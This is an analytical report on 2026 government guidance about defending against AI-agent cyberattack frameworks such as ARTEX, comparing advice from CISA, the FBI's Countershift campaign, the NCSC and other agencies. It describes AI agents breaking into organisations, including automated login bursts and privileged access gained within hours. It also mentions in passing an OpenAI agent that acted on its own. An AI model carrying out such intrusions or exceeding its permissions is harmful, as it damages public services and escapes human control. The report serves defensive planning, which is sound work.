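CISA asks organisations to copy their logs to a separate security information and event management platform, which gathers records from many machines and searches them for suspicious patterns. If an intruder deletes the records on one server, the copy survives. Mexico's tax authority could have used such a copy to show whether anyone had broken in. Storage and licences cost money every year. An agency that can't afford staff to read the records should still keep them, because investigators will need them after a breach.

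CISA recommends alarms for bursts of activity, disabled security tools and unusual outgoing traffic. The frameworks may contact outside services while they exploit a flaw or copy data, so an alarm should sound when a database server connects to the internet for the first time. Bursts are even easier to recognise. At the Asian universities, the agents tried roughly 80 logins a minute for more than six hours, which a simple rule not designed for AI attacks could have caught.

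Such a rule is easy to write, but responding to its alarms takes more work because somebody has to tell real ones from those caused by backups, software updates and forgetful employees. In *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks*, Zurier (2026) quotes Harry Thomas of the security company Frenos on the employee who gets an alert at 2 a.m. at a small water utility. That person may also have to work out which equipment they can disconnect without interrupting the water supply.

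### Preparing to respond

To address Thomas's problem, CISA advises each organisation to name in advance the people who may carry out containment, which means cutting off an account, machine or network to stop an attack from spreading. It also advises approving and testing these actions beforehand. ConnectWise took its backup service offline two days after it first noticed suspicious activity. Advance approval might have shortened that delay, although the company also needed time to find the unauthorised access. For a small agency, this is probably the easiest item on the list, since it takes a meeting, a page of instructions and a test at a quiet hour. However, it only helps if someone with the authority to act is available when an attack happens, including at night.

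Rehearsal takes more time. CISA wants organisations to practise for attacks on public-facing systems, stolen identities, misuse of the permissions that programs use to exchange data, and leaked passwords or keys. Practising for leaked credentials is sensible even for experts, since CISA itself took more than 48 hours to cancel many of those that a contractor had exposed on GitHub. A ministry can easily spare staff for half a day of practice, but in Braham, the Minnesota city whose water plant stopped, it would occupy both members of the public works staff.

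Staff should also practise saving evidence, including disk images, the contents of memory and diagnostic files from network appliances. A town is unlikely to have anyone who can analyse this material, but its staff can learn to save it before restarting a machine. The town would need an outside firm for the analysis, and by late autumn those firms were short of staff.

### How other governments' advice differs

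Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) issued its own guidance, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, on 24 November, after what it called "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports the agency's view that ordinary good practice could prevent nearly everything it has seen, though CISA did not claim as much. The NCSC also warned that the frameworks are noisy and easy to detect now, but may become harder to detect if their developers start to value stealth. It listed three tools missing from CISA's alert (RedAmon, Xalgorix and Darkmoon) and advised readers not to attach much importance to any single name.

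The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security estimated in a November advisory, *Cyber threat actors increasingly use automated and AI-enabled tools in cyber attacks* (2026), that ARTEX accounted for about 46 per cent of the AI-enabled attack infrastructure it had found worldwide. CyberStrikeAI had 28 per cent and PentAGI 14 per cent. These are shares of installations, which may differ from shares of attacks, but a detection rule written only for ARTEX would still miss a lot.

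Canada's main advice, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Agentic artificial intelligence is accelerating cyber attacks* (2026), came out five weeks before CISA's alert. Its list adds protected or offline backups, which CISA's omits, and a review of the access held by outside cloud applications. The Cyber Centre advises organisations to practise for incidents that unfold "within hours rather than days". It also asks operators of critical infrastructure to prepare for being unable to use or trust their suppliers and communications. The advice about suppliers would have been good for ConnectWise's customers, because the compromised supplier was looking after their backups.

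Switzerland recommends the fastest patching. In *Cyberangriffe mit KI-Agenten*, the Swiss federal cybersecurity office (BACS) advises companies to install critical fixes on internet-facing systems within 24 hours. CISA's shortest standard deadline is three days, but it is an order to agencies rather than advice to companies. BACS also recommends regular penetration tests and multifactor authentication "without exception" for internal resources reachable from the internet.

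Another Swiss suggestion, blocking connections from other countries, suits public bodies less well. A town could reasonably apply it to a staff login page, but citizens abroad need to reach tax and pension sites, and an attacker can rent a server inside the country. BACS reported that every AI-assisted attack it knew of in Switzerland had succeeded. This is poor evidence of how often such attacks succeed, because victims are much more likely to report a break-in than a failed attempt.

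Italy's national cybersecurity agency, ACN, issued six rules and called on the leaders of companies and public bodies to eliminate technical debt, the upgrades and repairs that an organisation has put off (Sky TG24's *Cybersecurity, come proteggere le aziende dagli attacchi hacker AI* (2026)). Its director, Andrea Quacivi, warned that this debt could become "fatal" (Sky TG24's *Attacchi hacker in Italia, trovate tracce d'azione di agenti AI* (2026)). Technicians can install fixes, but replacing a registry system that no longer receives them requires funding that only senior leaders can approve.

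Germany had already issued a broader warning in August. After an OpenAI agent acted on its own, the federal cybersecurity office, BSI, and the domestic intelligence service warned of growing dangers from powerful AI systems, but they also saw opportunities (n-tv's *Sicherheitsbehörden warnen vor Bedrohung durch mächtige KI-Systeme* (2026)). Involving the intelligence service makes sense, since it has to investigate foreign spies who use these tools.

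### The FBI's Countershift programme

The FBI launched a campaign called Countershift on the day CISA published its alert. Sanders (2026), in *FBI launches new plan to protect Americans from cyberattacks*, reports that the campaign will run until 1 March 2027, involve all 55 FBI field offices and draw on experts from CISA and the NSA. It is open to organisations of every size, including local police forces.

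The FBI's Countershift campaign pairs six changes in the threat with six defensive actions, according to *As Threats Evolve, FBI Helps Operators Keep Pace* (gHale, 2026). The first change is the speed of AI-assisted attacks. The others, listed in *FBI’s Countershift cyber campaign focuses on thwarting attackers’ use of AI tools* (Otto, 2026), are stolen software credentials, tampered updates, impersonation, AI tools connected to sensitive systems, and outages that disable recovery systems. CISA's alert barely covers the last four. The risk of tampered updates complicates officials' advice to patch faster, because an agency that installs every update within hours has less time to discover that one is malicious.

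Otto also lists the Treasury among the recent victims linked to ARTEX, but does not say who made the link. If officials confirm the link, the FinCEN breach will no longer count as a federal case without reported evidence of AI.

The FBI hopes victims will report attacks sooner. Brett Leatherman, who leads its Cyber Division, said early reports let the bureau warn others and pursue the attackers. If the FBI has already seen an attack at three companies, Thomas wants a fourth to hear about it in time to act. Such warnings would help most when attackers move from one victim to the next, as they did in Mexico, and much less against a framework that attacks hundreds of organisations at once.

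John Strand, owner of the security testing company Black Hills Information Security, says in *Examining FBI's New "Countershift" Cyber Resilience Initiative* (The IT Nerd, 2026) that campaigns of this kind usually achieve very little and tend to "preach to the choir". He considers the recommendations sound and has some hope that the FBI's involvement will draw attention to them, but thinks funding towns and cities would help more. Ninety days is also an awkward length for local government, because a council could hold a rehearsal in that time but may struggle to hire anyone before March if it has already set its annual budget.

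### Which defences can act within three hours

Some ARTEX intrusions took less than three hours from first targeting to privileged access. That speed may not be typical, but it is hard to defend against.

If an agent begins work on an agency's server at 1 a.m. on a Saturday and has administrator rights by 4 a.m., an analyst who opens the alerts at 8 a.m. on Monday is 52 hours late. If an alarm instead goes off after 20 minutes and an employee on call takes 30 minutes to examine it, an employee with authority to act can cut off the server at 1.50 a.m. If it then takes two and a half hours to reach a manager who can approve the shutdown, the server stays connected until 4.20 a.m., 20 minutes too late. These response times are assumptions, but the slower ones in the table come from real cases and rules.

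| Defence | Time it takes | In time for 4 a.m.? |
|---|---|---|
| Fix, strong login or network boundary already in place | None | Yes |
| Automatic lock or isolation | Seconds or minutes after an alarm | Yes, if the alarm goes off |
| Employee on call with advance approval | 50 minutes in the example | Yes |
| Employee on call who needs a manager's approval | 3 hours 20 minutes in the example | No |
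| Investigation, then shutdown, as at ConnectWise | About 2 days | No |
| Confirmation of an attack, as at the European Commission | 4 days | No |
| Patch within the Swiss limit | Up to 24 hours | Only if staff finished before the attack |
| Patch within CISA's shortest standard deadline | Up to 3 days | Only if staff finished before the attack |
| Patch at the median speed in Verizon's study | 43 days | Only if staff finished before the attack |

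A three-day patching deadline is still useful against a three-hour attack, because the deadline runs from when CISA adds a flaw to its catalogue, while the three hours start when an agent reaches a particular agency. The deadline limits how long the flaw is open to any attacker. Cutting that time from 43 days to three would prevent about 93 per cent of break-ins through the flaw if attacks arrived evenly over the 43 days. The real benefit is probably smaller because attackers tend to arrive early, and according to Checkmarx's figures they often do so within two days of a flaw's disclosure.

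Three hours is also longer than some stages of an intrusion take. The agents at the Asian university exploited the imaging software in about 11 minutes. The employee in the example would arrive too late to prevent that, but perhaps in time to stop the intruder from reaching other systems.

### Automatic containment

According to *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* (Constantin, 2026), the FBI's notice of 5 December recommends automating basic containment for attacks this fast, such as revoking stolen credentials and isolating systems, and having staff review the response afterwards. The notice also calls for a person to approve each payment. This division is sensible because staff can restore an employee's login within minutes, while money sent to a criminal may never be recovered.

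The choice is harder when a system provides a public service, because cutting it off also does harm. Let *p* be the probability that an alarm is real, *L* the harm an unchecked intrusion would do and *C* the harm of cutting off the system. If containment stops the attack, it is worthwhile on average when *p* × *L* is greater than *C*, or *p* is greater than *C*/*L*. If locking one clerk's account does a hundredth of the harm of an intrusion, it is worthwhile even when the alarm has only a 2 per cent chance of being real. If closing a benefits portal does half as much harm as the intrusion, the probability has to exceed 50 per cent. Agencies cannot measure these harms precisely, but they clearly need different rules for a clerk's account and a benefits portal.

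Automatic rules can also cause the disruption an attacker wants. Storm-0940 made more than 151,000 failed login attempts on 327 accounts, an average of about 460 each. A rule that locked an account after ten failures would probably have shut out nearly all 327 users, even though no attempt succeeded. An attacker could deliberately trigger such a rule to stop a department from working. Slowing repeated attempts and requiring a second proof of identity are safer because legitimate users can still get in.

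These rules do not require AI. Some security specialists would go further and let AI agents decide how to respond, since attackers' agents don't have to wait for a person. Roy Katmor of Orchid Security told Zurier that companies can't counter autonomous attacks just by hiring more people, and he wants federal money for automated defences. But NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* cautions that defenders cannot use AI in the same way as attackers. One likely reason is that a defensive agent could crash an agency's own server and cause the kind of outage the agency wanted to prevent, whereas an attacker loses little by crashing someone else's. David Chismon, a chief technology officer at the NCSC, has warned that autonomous defences are not yet mature enough to rely on, and expects AI to help attackers more in the short term.

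An agency could reasonably automate narrow actions that staff can easily undo, such as revoking a token or isolating one laptop, and leave shutting down an entire service to a named person with advance approval. Mboizi (2026), in *FBI Countershift Pushes for Faster Cyber Response*, reports that the FBI's campaign also asks organisations to decide who can approve actions that may interrupt critical services. At a water utility, the people who run the pumps have to provide the list of what staff may safely disconnect, and they need to know how to keep the water flowing by hand.

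When a shutdown can wait a few hours, warning the public reduces the harm. Canada told citizens that some web pages might go offline for patching and promised to notify affected people and organisations "as quickly as possible", according to The Straits Times' *Canada detects AI-enabled cyber intrusion, may take public websites offline* (2026). A three-hour intrusion would leave no time to warn the public, so an agency should already have a telephone line or paper form ready.

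### CISA's cuts and help for local governments

Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, called the breaches of federal systems "a call to action". According to Pavithran, Thompson said that job cuts had weakened CISA and that the agency had gone nearly two years without a Senate-confirmed leader. He wants the government to rebuild it.

Thompson has a political interest in blaming the administration, and the breaches do not by themselves show that the cuts were responsible. CISA issued its patching directive and its November alert under an acting director, so the vacancy has not stopped its work. But an acting director usually has less influence in budget arguments and less certainty about the following year. Staff losses may matter more. In June, CISA offered to help agencies look for intruders when they patched the worst flaws. That help takes experienced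 people, and several agencies may need it in the same week, as they probably did in November.

The administration says it is already responding across the whole government. Officials describe Countershift in those terms in *New FBI program targets AI cyberattacks* (Caputo, 2026), and Sanders quotes the administration on a "coordinated" effort to modernise federal systems and protect infrastructure. The FBI's director, Kash Patel, said the aim was to help organisations prepare, respond faster and report intrusions more easily. With the FBI, CISA and the NSA working on one campaign, a small utility might not have to contact all three. But coordination does not make up for a lack of staff, and Countershift gives more work to FBI field offices that were already short of people.

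State and local bodies need money and people more than further advice. Thomas wants the federal government to pay for round-the-clock monitoring that small operators can share, and for regional responders who understand industrial equipment. Louis Eichenbaum of the security company ColorTokens proposed something similar, along with detection rules that would work in the tools these operators already own. Both men work for companies that could profit from such spending, but the staffing figures support sharing the monitoring. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one person on watch at all times takes more than four full-time employees, before holidays and illness. Thirty towns each doing this separately would need at least 126 people. A shared centre could run with far fewer, because alarms at most towns are rare.

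A shared centre needs access to every member's network, which would make it as attractive a target as ConnectWise, and its staff may not know which pump a town can do without. It would still be an improvement for a town where nobody responds to alarms overnight.

### Response firms turn victims away

An agency that can't investigate an intrusion itself normally hires an incident response firm to find out how the attackers got in, remove them and help restore services. In October some of these firms ran out of staff. Claims Journal's *Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge* (2026) reports a Reuters survey of 16 response, technology and insurance companies. Guy Segal, chief executive of the Israeli firm Sygnia, told Reuters that his firm turned away as many victims on 29 October as it had from January to June.

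Most of the companies reported a sharp rise that month, but they measured different things:

| Company | Reported change | What it measured |
|---|---|---|
| GuidePoint Security | Fivefold increase | Calls from regular customers for response teams |
| Sygnia | Tripled from October 2025 | Cyberattacks |
| Wiz | Threefold increase | Requests to investigate suspected breaches |
| Cisco | More than double its 2026 average | Incidents |
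| Kroll | 72% above October 2025 | Incidents |
| LevelBlue | 60% above October 2025 | Incidents |
| Rapid7 | 41% above October 2025; severe cases level | Incidents |
| Booz Allen Hamilton | 27% above October 2025 | Incidents |
| Sophos | No change from October 2025; billable hours up 23% | Incidents |
| Huntress | No change from October 2025 | Incidents |

Calls can rise faster than breaches when alarming news makes customers check things they would normally ignore. Rapid7's Christiaan Beek was wary of the idea that hackers with AI were overwhelming defenders, because his firm's severe cases had not increased. Sophos had no more incidents than a year earlier but spent more hours on them, so a firm may have less time for new customers even if its incident count has not risen. The survey is therefore better evidence of a shortage of responders than of a surge in AI-assisted attacks.

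Reuters did not report how many of the rejected victims were public bodies, but small ones are at a disadvantage. Sygnia had no capacity for new business, so a town without an existing contract could easily be among the last to get help, while a bank that pays a yearly fee for guaranteed help gets a team. Several towns could buy such a contract together, though a simultaneous attack on all of them might exceed what it covers.

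Hiring won't solve this quickly. Strand told Zurier that he expects demand and pay for experienced security staff to rise sharply over the next few months, and private firms can usually outbid a county. He also suggested that employers recruit new graduates, which is more realistic for public bodies, but graduates need experienced colleagues to learn from.

The criminals were also short of time, according to Segal. When one American company agreed to pay a ransomware gang, the gang said it was too busy and asked the company to wait.

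### Whether basic hygiene is enough

The NCSC's claim that good practice would prevent nearly all the attacks it has seen fits most of the documented breaches. The attackers used catalogued flaws, passwords based on employee numbers, passwords stored in readable form and controllers left on factory settings. However, prompt patching could not have protected the university from an unknown flaw, or ConnectWise's customers from sign-ins by a supplier they trusted. Standard advice also includes restricting access to the imaging software and limiting the supplier's permissions, so the claim still holds fairly well if "hygiene" includes everything on CISA's list.

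It is unclear whether organisations will follow the advice, which they have had for years. The NCSC had earlier forecast that by 2027 AI tools would almost certainly increase attacks on systems without the latest fixes. Earlier in 2026 its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told organisations to prepare for a "patch wave", a rush of updates after AI uncovered long-hidden flaws, The Record reported. His warning proved accurate, but on 21 October some governments in Europe still had to take websites offline after researchers used AI to find old flaws in PHP.

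More than half of the major US federal agencies had reported serious weaknesses in their controls, although CISA had been publishing directives for years. In 2025, organisations in general fully fixed only about a quarter of the flaws in CISA's catalogue, a smaller share than the year before. There may have been more flaws to fix, or fewer people to fix them. Ignorance of the danger is unlikely to be the main explanation, because attackers were known to be using those flaws.

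Incentives also affect how quickly technicians install updates. Citizens complain the same day if a technician takes the tax portal down to patch it. Putting off the update usually causes no trouble, and a successor may have to deal with the eventual breach. Cloud companies have more reason to hurry, because they can lose their federal certification if they ignore the new patching rules. Strand thinks public warnings may have some of the same effect, because organisations that received one may later have to explain how they responded.

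The British agency does not expect advice to be enough either. NCSC's *Cyber chief* blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving longstanding weaknesses exposed and calls for urgent investment. A town can follow some of CISA's list this month with its existing staff, by disconnecting forgotten machines, tightening logins and deciding who may take systems offline. Replacing an unsupported registry system or dividing up an old network takes years of funding, which neither CISA's alert nor a 90-day campaign provides.
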